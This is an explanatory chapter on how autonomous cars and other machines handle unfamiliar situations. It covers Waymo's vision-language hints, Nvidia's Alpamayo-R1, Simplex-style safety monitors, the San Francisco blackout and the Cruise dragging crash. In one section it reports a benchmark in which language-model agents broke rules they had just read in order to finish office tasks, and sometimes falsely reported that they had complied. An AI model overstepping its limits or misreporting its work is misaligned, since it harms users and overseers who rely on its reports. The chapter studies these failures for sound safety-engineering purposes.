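A vision-language model that writes out its reasoning one token at a time is usually too slow to steer a car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes a system in which fast models combine camera, lidar and radar data and control the car from moment to moment. A slower vision-language model, trained with Gemini, interprets scenes far outside the usual training data, such as a police officer giving hand signals at a collision, and passes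 "hints" to the rest of the system. Waymo does not let the slower model control the car because it cannot respond in time and is not good enough at judging where things are. A separate validation layer checks each planned path.

This resembles the robots of around 1990 that paired a fast controller with a slow planner, and the delay causes a similar difficulty. If a hint takes two seconds to arrive, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 20 m before receiving it. The vehicle in the earlier stopping example needed only 12 m to stop. The fast models therefore have to control the car without the hint for those two seconds, even if they only slow it down. They also have to discard the hint if the officer has waved the car on in the meantime.

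Waymo's account includes no figures for how much the hints improve driving. In the collision behind Waymo's hand-signal recall, the car had already understood the officer's signal, so a hint explaining the signal would not have prevented the collision unless the fast models had stored the hint.

Designers can reduce the delay by using a smaller model, but they usually lose accuracy. In ASIMOV-2.0, GPT-5-mini was 20 percent less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying risks. Robots can also rely on simpler safety systems. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes low-level ones, such as collision avoidance, that operate underneath the model's reasoning about what is safe.

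### A driving model that gives its reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a single Nvidia model that does both the reasoning and the driving. The model takes in recent images from several cameras and a record of the car's motion. It first writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, then produces a trajectory based on that explanation. A final component turns the trajectory into 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, that the car can physically follow.

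Nvidia's researchers found serious faults in the explanations that earlier driving models had learned from. Many offered only vague advice to be cautious, or gave sunny weather as a reason for a decision. Others referred to events that had not happened yet, because whoever wrote them had seen the whole video. The researchers built a new collection in which each explanation links something visible at the time to a specific driving decision. They trained their model on these explanations, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve its reasoning and make its actions match that reasoning.

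Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories. In simulated driving, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters with other road users. The figures come from the company itself, and because they are relative, they don't show how often the model still failed. But they are evidence that reasoning in words can improve driving as well as describe it.

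Nvidia measured a total delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. A car at 30 m/s travels about 3 m in that time. This is fast enough for control, but the delay depends on hardware and settings. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) found that a model in the same series needed about a quarter of a second just to prepare its input. Comparing possible trajectories is useful in an unfamiliar scene, but when the model generated six instead of one, two of the reasoning stages took more than five times as long because it processed a separate copy of the input for each trajectory.

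The written reasons help an engineer or a safety monitor only if they match what the car does. A model could write that it will give way to a pedestrian and then produce a trajectory in which the car doesn't slow down. Reinforcement learning improved the consistency between Alpamayo-R1's reasons and its actions by 37 percent, so the earlier training had left a good deal of inconsistency. The reported 45 percent improvement in the quality of the reasoning is weaker evidence because another AI model did the grading.

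Consistency doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the action. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests this more directly on the later Alpamayo 1.5. It asks the model which visible objects are affecting the driving and which are irrelevant, and separately measures how the model's trajectories change when conditions change. If a car is braking because of a cyclist, for example, it should stop braking when the cyclist is no longer there.

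### Firm rules or judgement

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, discusses when developers should give a trained model firm rules and when they should rely on its judgement. Claude is a general-purpose AI model rather than a vehicle, but the choice resembles the one between legal rules and standards that Kaplow analysed.

Anthropic argues that rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, make violations easier to spot, and don't depend on the model's judgement. But no set of rules can cover every situation, and a model that follows rules rigidly may do harm in cases where they don't serve their purpose. Judgement adapts better to new situations but is harder for outsiders to predict and evaluate.

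The company generally favours judgement and tries to explain the rules it imposes. It considers firm rules most useful where mistakes would be very serious, where the model's judgement may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm rule would encourage people to manipulate the model. The constitution therefore includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

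Anthropic also worries that training a model to follow a narrow rule may affect its behavior more broadly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person asking, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people in other situations.

To test the whole argument, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, one on rules and one on judgement, and compare them in unfamiliar situations. The ASIMOV results provide evidence for or against only part of it. A short, general text worked as well as 128 detailed rules when the model had ordinary values, but the detailed rules were far more robust when the prompt reversed those values. This fits Anthropic's view of when each approach works best, but the experiment varied only the prompt, so it provides little evidence about the effects of training.

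### A threshold for breaking rules

A designer can also let a model use judgement within a firm limit. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, May 2026) tested this idea on simulated pedestrians controlled by language models. The model describes the scene and then scores five factors from 1 to 100. One is the legitimacy of breaking the rule, which is high only if obeying would cause real harm, the violation is as small as possible, and no lawful alternative would achieve the same result.

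Each pedestrian has a threshold and must obey the rule if the legitimacy score falls below it, however much the pedestrian would gain by breaking the rule. In one example, crossing at a red light scores 78 during a fire and 18 at the same crossing the next day. A pedestrian with a threshold of 50 would cross during the fire but wait the next day.

The researchers compared the full design with a version that lacked the threshold and with an ordinary language-model agent. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the results were:

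| Design | Jaywalked when late for a meeting and others were doing so (%) | Broke unrelated rules during a fire (%) | Obeyed a traffic officer during a fire (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 4 | 2 | 94 |
| No threshold | 39 | 21 | 78 |
| Ordinary agent | 58 | 31 | 16 |

The threshold kept agents from treating convenience as an emergency, but they still chose to break the relevant traffic rules 81 percent of the time during the fire. Ordinary agents did so only 12 percent of the time because their software rated the importance of events mainly by how socially unusual they were. A kitchen fire scored about the same as a red light, and some agents continued their conversations during the fire.

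The threshold is only an instruction in the prompt, so the model could ignore it. The same model also supplies the legitimacy score, so ordinary code could enforce the comparison but couldn't make the score correct. The characters' thresholds were based on their personalities, with bolder characters getting lower ones. A carmaker would instead have to choose and defend a threshold for its whole fleet.

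The agents' obedience to officers is also open to question. Officers told the agents to hold back during the fire, and the agents usually obeyed even when their own legitimacy scores were above the threshold. Yehia and colleagues count this as a success, but it would be disastrous if an officer was wrong about the fire. Their experiments did not include conflicting authorities, and the models they used were already old by 2026.

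### Rules that agents read and then break

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., November 2026) tested language-model agents whose only reason to break a rule was an unfinished task, unlike the pedestrians in the fire, who had a good reason. Each of its 97 office assignments could be completed only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that still lacked one of its two required signatures. The user was away, and nobody was available to grant an exception. The right course was to do what the rule allowed, stop and report back. A driverless car faces a similar conflict when it can reach its destination only by entering a closed road.

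Averaged over 12 open-weight models, agents broke the rule in 4.7 percent of runs when the user had stated it, and in 32.2 percent when the same rule was in a company document. When agents were told to keep going until the work was done, and were sent back up to six times if they stopped early, the rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 percent.

With the added pressure, the agents had already seen the rule in their input in 98.3 percent of their violations of document rules. In 87 of 98 such cases examined closely, the agent had first written the rule down in its own reasoning. One agent noted that a special payment option was only for payments that a bank had returned. It then used that option to release a payment with a missing signature, and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the rule instead of a document, the same model did not release the payment through six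 reminders.

These results support Anthropic's concern that a model's judgement may not hold up under pressure, although none of the 12 models was Anthropic's. They also show that a firm written rule does not ensure compliance. The conventional rule checkers described earlier reject or penalise every plan in which they detect a violation, but a learned model may read a rule, state it correctly and still give more weight to finishing the task. How often this happens varies widely between models. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1 percent of the document rules, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 percent.

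Lee and colleagues examined 178 violations that occurred only under pressure, and in 60 of them the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied. The researchers detected violations from the tools' logs and the state of the server, and ignored the agents' explanations. An operator of autonomous machines would need similar records, because an agent can break a rule while citing it in a plausible written explanation.

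## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and asking for help

The office agents that broke their rules had read them, but a car or aircraft often gets no notice that it is in an unexpected condition. It can slow down, decide in a different way or ask a person for help only if its software detects that its usual way of deciding no longer applies.

### Domain checks and disagreement

The simplest detector compares current conditions with the operational design domain. A daylight shuttle, for example, can check its clock, light sensor, position and speed against the listed limits, and end its trip if any reading falls outside them. Engineers can verify such a check easily, but it covers only conditions that somebody listed and the vehicle can measure. A power cut in a city changes neither the road type nor the weather, so a vehicle could pass every check during one.

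Other detectors measure disagreement between sensors or models. Lidar may register a cloud of steam as a solid object while radar passes through it, and the mismatch shows that at least one reading is misleading. Designers can apply the same idea to neural networks by training several on the same task from different starting points and measuring how much their answers vary. If five networks all estimate that an object is about 30 m away, the scene probably resembles their training data, but it probably doesn't if their estimates range from 12 to 60 m. However, networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so five networks trained without examples of smoke may all classify a smoke-filled road as clear.

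### Distance from past experience

A detector can also compare the current scene with the machine's own records. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe one that works on scenes put into words. A small language model turns the description of each past scene into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that scenes with similar meanings get similar lists. During operation, the detector embeds the current scene and compares it with each stored one using the formula

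similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the two lists, treated as vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is the highest similarity with its sign reversed, so a scene that closely resembles even one past scene gets a low score.

The detector then needs a threshold. Sinha and colleagues scored every past scene against all the others and, in their tests, set the threshold so that 95 percent of past scenes scored at or below it. The detector therefore flags about 5 percent of ordinary scenes. It can run 20 times a second, which would produce about one false flag per second on average in ordinary operation. A working vehicle would need a much stricter threshold, or a rule that raises an alarm only after several flags in a row.

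### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the threshold with a guarantee. Engineers collect n ordinary scenes that the detector has not used before, calculate their scores and sort them from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a rate ε, they set the threshold at the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scenes and a limit of 1 percent, k is 990. If the next scene comes from the same mix as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent.

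The guarantee holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how well the detector works. It limits false alarms but not missed detections, so even a random number generator would satisfy it while catching only 1 percent of novel scenes.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the new scene and the calibration scenes are so alike statistically that their order carries no information. A novel event breaks this assumption by definition, so the method cannot guarantee any particular chance of detecting it. A gradual change can also break it. If engineers calibrate a detector in summer, ordinary winter scenes may all score higher, and the false-alarm rate can rise far above 1 percent. Successive video frames also resemble one another, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. Sinha and colleagues left conformal thresholds to future work.

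### Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

Many detectors check only one component, for example by testing whether the vision system has located a landing pad correctly. Sinha and colleagues point out that an air taxi may have high confidence that it can land on a rooftop when the building is on fire. A car's software may recognise both a truck and a traffic light without detecting that the light is cargo on the back of the truck. An embedding of a description of the whole scene can differ from the embeddings of all stored scenes even when each object is familiar.

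Tests of the detector used written scenes for a warehouse robot, a driverless taxi and an air taxi. Once the stored scenes covered enough of the ordinary objects and combinations, the detector was more accurate than GPT-4, even when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. A language model with 110 million parameters, small by current standards, often did better than larger ones. Variety in the stored scenes helped more than quantity, so many more hours on the same streets would add little.

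An unfamiliar scene may be harmless, so the detector's alarm starts a second stage, in which a larger language model judges whether the machine needs to act. On the air-taxi scenes, the results were:

| Model | Dangerous scenes where it intervened (%) | Harmless scenes where it intervened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82 | 28 |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65 | 6 |
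| GPT-4, step by step | 89 | 10 |

The planner has to allow for the time the language model takes to reason. In Sinha and colleagues' design, a drone continually plans routes to safe places, such as a parking lot and an open field, that all share the same opening stretch. After an alarm, the drone follows that stretch, usually slowing down, while the language model chooses among the routes. The team proved that the drone will reach the chosen place if the model answers within a set time and the drone moves as predicted. It reached the chosen place in all 500 simulated flights. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23 percent of flights, and one that started planning an escape only after the alarm succeeded in 15 percent.

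The simulation allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to answer. When the team timed the components for a real drone, the fast detector took about a twentieth of a second, but GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, the most accurate method in the table, took 18.9 seconds on average. That is far too slow for the simulated planner, since the simulated drone would fly 47 m in that time at its average speed of 2.5 m/s. Later driving systems handle the delay differently. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 reasons and plans in about a tenth of a second, and Waymo keeps fast models in control while a slower one sends hints.

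### Monopoly with changed rules

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON to develop machines that act appropriately in new situations. The programme defined novelty as a violation of the stated or unstated assumptions in a machine's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the programme's eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

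In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report how their program handled unexpected changes to the board game Monopoly. An independent evaluator ran trials of 100 games against three simple computer opponents. At some point in each trial, the evaluator changed the game without warning and left the change in place. The program recorded what it expected, such as each rent and the odds of each dice roll, and updated its strategy when the game departed from those expectations. A detection counted only if the program had raised no false alarm before the change. The program scored best of those tested on most measures.

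| Type of change | Detected when easy / medium / hard (%) | Games won when easy / medium / hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object or action | 40 / 47 / 48 | 71 / 65 / 29 |
| Changed values, such as rents | 90 / 90 / 75 | 70 / 94 / 62 |
| Rearranged board | 52 / 32 / 32 | 75 / 78 / 82 |

Before any change, the program won 76 percent of its games. It was good at detecting changes in quantities it already tracked and much worse at detecting other changes.

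The program did not win more often where it detected more changes. On the hardest rearranged boards, it detected only a third of the changes but won more often than usual, probably because it read the current layout from the game at every turn and could adjust without detecting that anything had changed. With the hardest new objects and actions, it detected about half of the changes but won 29 percent of its games, little more than the 25 percent expected of four equal players, so noticing a change did not ensure a useful response. The best competing team detected half as many of these changes and won 43 percent of its games.

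*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scoring scheme for a simulated military mission. A program earns one point if it understands the novelty and completes the mission, and half a point if it understands the novelty just well enough to justify calling the mission off. For an autonomous car, the value of giving up depends on where the car stops.

### Why most alarms are false

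When novel events are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches nearly all of those events. Suppose a car meets one novel event per 10,000 km, and its detector catches 95 percent of these events but also raises one false alarm per 1,000 km. Over a million kilometres, the car meets 100 novel events. The detector catches 95 of them and raises 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 9 percent of its alarms are real.

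Catching every novel event would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 9.1 percent. To make half of them real, engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one per 10,500 km.

A slower second stage can reduce false alarms. If a language model as accurate as GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning reviewed each alarm, it would keep about 85 of the 95 true alarms and 100 of the 1,000 false ones. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be true, but the system would miss 15 novel events instead of 5. This assumes that results on written scenes would apply to real driving.

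Frequent false alarms would be dangerous if each one triggered an emergency stop, but they would matter little if the car only asked a person a short question. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. At these rates, the whole fleet would produce about 38 false alarms an hour, which one or two people could handle.

### Asking a remote assistant

Robotaxi companies employ people to help their cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistants neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. A car sends a specific question, an assistant answers, and the driving software decides whether to use the answer. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an assistant in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the assistant is abroad. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for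 a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on this help. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven driverless-vehicle companies he asked refused to say how often their assistants step in. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin incident, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus after an assistant gave a wrong answer, is evidence against that claim.

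### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. The utility said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m., according to Smart Cities Dive, and it peaked two hours later. For several hours, Waymo's cars handled the dark traffic lights without much trouble by following their rule to treat them as four-way stops.

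According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the cars' requests to remote assistants for confirmation rose far above their usual number at about 5 p.m., and the answers slowed down. Cars waiting at intersections for an answer added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. It had begun returning cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

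Emergency crews were already having trouble by then. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, Mayor Daniel Lurie messaged Waymo at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. It was the first of five such messages in three hours. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

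Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative, citing trade secrets, would not say how many cars had stalled at a conference with regulators on January 9. Three weeks later, the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which they could not proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, though SFCTA and others have reported the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

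More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo adds that some cars were stuck in ordinary traffic rather than stopped at dark signals. The total therefore includes cars that were not waiting for confirmation, but it leaves out waits of less than two minutes.

### Why the queue grew

A simple calculation shows how a system that works well on ordinary days can fail this way. The numbers of cars and assistants are roughly Waymo's, but the other figures are illustrative because Waymo has not published them.

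Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes one minute. The fleet averages 25 requests a minute, and 70 assistants can answer 70 a minute. If the causes are unrelated (a fallen branch in Phoenix, a parade in Atlanta), the number of requests per minute usually stays within about five of the average and would practically never exceed 70.

Now suppose that 600 of the cars are in a blackout and each asks for help every six minutes. They send 100 requests a minute and the other 2,400 cars send 20, so at first the backlog grows by 50 a minute. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the growth slows and then stops, but by then about 300 of the 600 cars are standing still and the average wait is five minutes. About 100 cars in other cities are waiting too, unless the company moves them up the queue.

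The 70 assistants could easily handle unexpected problems that affected cars independently, but the blackout caused the same problem for hundreds of cars at once. To keep up, the company in this example would need 120 assistants, all available at short notice. It could instead tell every car in the area that the power is out. If the cars then asked for help a quarter as often, the total would fall to 45 requests a minute and no queue would form.

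The real situation was probably worse in one way, because stopped cars block other cars. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that a company may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its software treats each car as independent.

### Waymo's remedy and its critics

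Waymo chose to reduce how often its cars request confirmation at dark traffic signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and had not yet adapted them to its present size. Waymo can now mark a region as having a power outage, which gives cars there more context so that they make fewer requests. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

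The alert corrects a weakness that no detector inside a car could have fixed. Each car had good reason to request help at one intersection but could not detect that hundreds of others were doing the same. The unusual conditions were visible only in the combined requests, and Waymo took almost an hour from the start of the surge to suspend service. But both measures, as Waymo describes them, address dark traffic signals, and an earthquake or a chemical leak would present different problems.

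Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo kept the service running at first so that passengers could reach their destinations. Cyprus Mail reported that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wanted federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophes.

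More staff would not help if the mobile network failed along with the power, which Smith says could happen. He also objects to letting a car wait in a traffic lane at all. On the industry's scale, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe condition without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. By this reasoning, asking for help is acceptable only if the car has somewhere safe to wait, and choosing that place is a separate problem.

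City officials questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. The fire and emergency departments wanted to send warnings about areas to avoid directly to Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to that during the hearing. A state law due to take effect that July would require driverless-car companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

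Three days after that deadline, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked the state for new standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026) reported that in November, with heavy rain and exceptionally high tides forecast, Waymo agreed to suspend its San Francisco service before the storm arrived. Waymo had already recalled cars that year for driving into floods. People decided on the suspension using a weather forecast, so the cars did not have to detect deep water themselves.

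## Fallback actions and safety monitors that combine the families

Waymo could suspend its service before the November storm because the forecast gave it time to plan. A machine that meets a problem without warning may have only seconds to switch to a safer action. Engineers often make this switch possible by combining two different kinds of controller.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the best-known arrangement, Simplex, in the 1990s. They wanted to let engineers try new control software on a running machine, with older, trusted software as a backup.

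A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a safety controller and a decision module. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The safety controller is simple enough to prove safe, but it may do the job poorly or only bring the machine to a stop. The decision module selects which controller runs the machine.

In each cycle, both controllers calculate a command from the latest sensor readings. The decision module then calculates every state the machine could reach before the next check if the advanced controller stays in control. If the safety controller could recover from all of those states, the module passes on the advanced controller's command. Otherwise, it passes on the safety controller's command.

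The condition for leaving the advanced controller in charge is

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R.

Here x is the current state and T is the time between checks. Reach(x, T) is the set of states the machine could reach in that time, whatever the advanced controller does. R is the recovery region, the set of states from which the safety controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, and ⊆ means "lies entirely inside".

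If the condition holds, the machine will still be in the recovery region at the next check, so the module can still switch then. The same argument applies at every later check, so the machine stays safe however badly the advanced controller behaves. Engineers therefore need proofs only about the safety controller, the decision module and the model of how the machine moves. A filter based on a control barrier function offers similar protection, but it changes the requested command as little as possible, while Simplex replaces it.

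### When to switch

The vehicle in the earlier stopping example travels at 10 m/s and needs 12 m to stop. Suppose its decision module checks it every 0.1 s and its safety controller simply brakes. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next check. The vehicle covers 1.01 m in that time, reaches 10.2 m/s and then needs another 12.44 m to stop. The module therefore has to switch to the safety controller when an obstacle is about 13.5 m away.

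If the designers forget the time between checks and switch at 12 m, they lose the guarantee. An obstacle just over 12 m away at one check may be only 11 m away at the next. The safety controller then brakes as hard as it can, but the collision still happens at about 3.8 m/s.

If the module switches too early, the vehicle loses the benefit of the advanced controller. If the designers allow for a wet road, on which the brakes slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s², the switching distance rises to about 20.4 m. The vehicle's sensors reach only 15 m, so the module could never detect whether the next 20.4 m were clear. The safety controller would take over whenever the vehicle reached 10 m/s, even on a dry and empty road.

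Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, stress that a monitor must detect trouble early enough for the trusted controller to deal with it, which requires a detailed analysis of the machine's dynamics. They reserve the name Simplex for systems that shut down after switching to the trusted controller. They use "runtime assurance" for the extended version, where the advanced controller can resume control once it behaves properly.

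### The aviation standard

Aviation has a published standard for this pattern, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The committee wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, which replaced one from 2017, as active.

The standard is for aircraft with a component that has not gone through aviation's usual approval process, such as a neural network or a car part with a long service record but no aviation paperwork. The component can also be a person. In the standard's example of a ground collision avoidance system, the unproven component is the pilot, because a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness.

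F3269 adds an input manager to a Simplex system. This component checks data before it reaches the monitor and the safety controller, which the standard calls a recovery function. For example, it might reject a compass heading above 360 degrees or check whether independent measurements are consistent.

Designers also have to set an outer boundary that the aircraft must never cross and an inner boundary at which the recovery function takes over. The space between them has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard recommends setting the inner boundary so that false alarms stay at an acceptable rate, and preventing rapid switching back and forth.

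Under the standard, the system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer boundary at all. In the 2024 flights of Guardrails on a modified F-16, the acceleration exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, so if 4 g was the outer boundary, the system failed.

The standard also defines where a system offers protection:

protected situations = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Each F is the set of situations in which engineers have shown that one recovery function works, and each M is the set in which they have shown that one monitor detects trouble. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only what both sides share. A drone is unprotected if it can detect engine failure but has no recovery function for it, or if it has a parachute but no monitor detects the fault.

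The formula does not ensure that the monitor picks a recovery function that works in the situation at hand. ASTM separately requires the monitor to select a suitable one, for example the one with the lowest risk.

### Letting a slower reasoner relax a rule

In Simplex, the simpler components make the final decision. This suits limits set by physics, but it can do harm when the limit is a rule that needs exceptions. A decision module that enforces a geofence without exception will stop Fisher and colleagues' crashing drone from crossing it, even if slower onboard software has correctly determined that it should.

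Designers can let the slower reasoner request that the monitor suspend a particular rule for a set period, but the reasoner cannot override physical limits such as stopping distance or terrain height. If the reasoner's response arrives late or not at all, the rule stays in force.

Suppose a lorry has broken down in front of a driverless car on a two-way road with a solid centre line. The reasoner suspends the ban on crossing the line for 20 s. Passing the lorry takes 6 s, and an oncoming vehicle at 15 m/s covers 90 m in that time. The monitor therefore lets the car pull out only if the road is clear for at least 90 m beyond the point where the car will return to its lane, and the reasoner cannot shorten that distance.

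Under this arrangement, a mistaken reasoner can make the car break the law but should not be able to make it hit anything its sensors have detected. But many rules protect people from things that sensors cannot detect. For example, a red light keeps a car out of an intersection that may look empty because a building hides an approaching vehicle. Designers therefore have to decide for each rule whether software may suspend it. The language-model agents that broke company rules to finish office tasks are a reason to let software suspend only a few.

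### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's cars use a related combination. Fast models drive, a slower vision-language model supplies hints, and a separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. This layer intervenes if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo considers such a layer essential because engineers struggle to understand the decisions of a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

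In its account, Waymo does not say whether a hint can relax a rule. If a police officer waves a car through a red light, for example, the validation layer will reject the correct trajectory unless it also has the information about the officer.

Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and says it incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Learning may help it apply traffic laws, which often need interpretation. But a Simplex decision module is valuable because it is simple enough to prove correct, and engineers cannot prove a large learned model correct. If Waymo has kept the physical checks separate from the learned parts, engineers may be able to prove those checks correct on their own.

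The layer's value also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the driving software. Suppose the software proposes a dangerous trajectory once every 10,000 km, and the layer misses one in a hundred of them. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous trajectory gets through once every million kilometres. But if half of the dangerous trajectories result from objects missing from a world model that both components use, the layer misses all of that half, and a dangerous trajectory gets through about every 20,000 km. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not give such figures.

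### Minimal risk conditions

Even a perfect monitor needs a safe action to switch to. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch itself off, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A car can usually stop, though stopping is much more dangerous in some places than in others.

In the car industry, a minimal risk condition is the state that a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk may be far from minimal.

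In December 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, over cars that braked too hard or became immobilised. NHTSA's *Investigation* notes that both problems can increase the risk of a crash.

Cruise ranked its fallbacks for faults by how well the car could still drive. A car with a minor fault finished its shift, and one with a more serious fault returned to base or pulled over. If the main driving software partly failed, the car slowed to a stop while steering away from places such as intersections. If that software failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

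After a collision, a separate program decided whether the car should pull over or stay where it was. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the decision depended on factors such as what the car had hit, which side took the impact and how severe it seemed.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a woman in San Francisco was crossing a street against the signal. She passed through the lane of an empty Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the events in a root-cause analysis, which Cruise (2024) published with redactions. These are the main steps, with times measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

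| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan indicate a possible collision, but the Cruise car's software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her; the software predicts that neither will enter the Cruise car's path |
| −0.78 | She lands 21.5 feet in front of the Cruise car, which is travelling at 18.4 mph |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
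| −0.25 | The software detects that something is in the way and commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a fault response, which makes the car stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

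The program located impacts using the positions of objects that the car was tracking with lidar. Just before the collision, the car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar. Only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, was still in view, so the program placed her beside the car.

A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. After a side impact, the car was programmed to move to the outermost lane and stop. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position. If the software had identified the impact location correctly, or if the map had been correct, the car would apparently have stayed where it was.

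After a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so by this stage it made no difference that it had stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian. Cruise's rules therefore allowed a car that might just have hit someone to set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. The rule would have been dangerous even if the software had located the impact correctly, because a person hit by the side of a car can also end up under it.

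One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time she was under the car. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. A general check for mechanical faults, which compared wheel speeds, stopped the car. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

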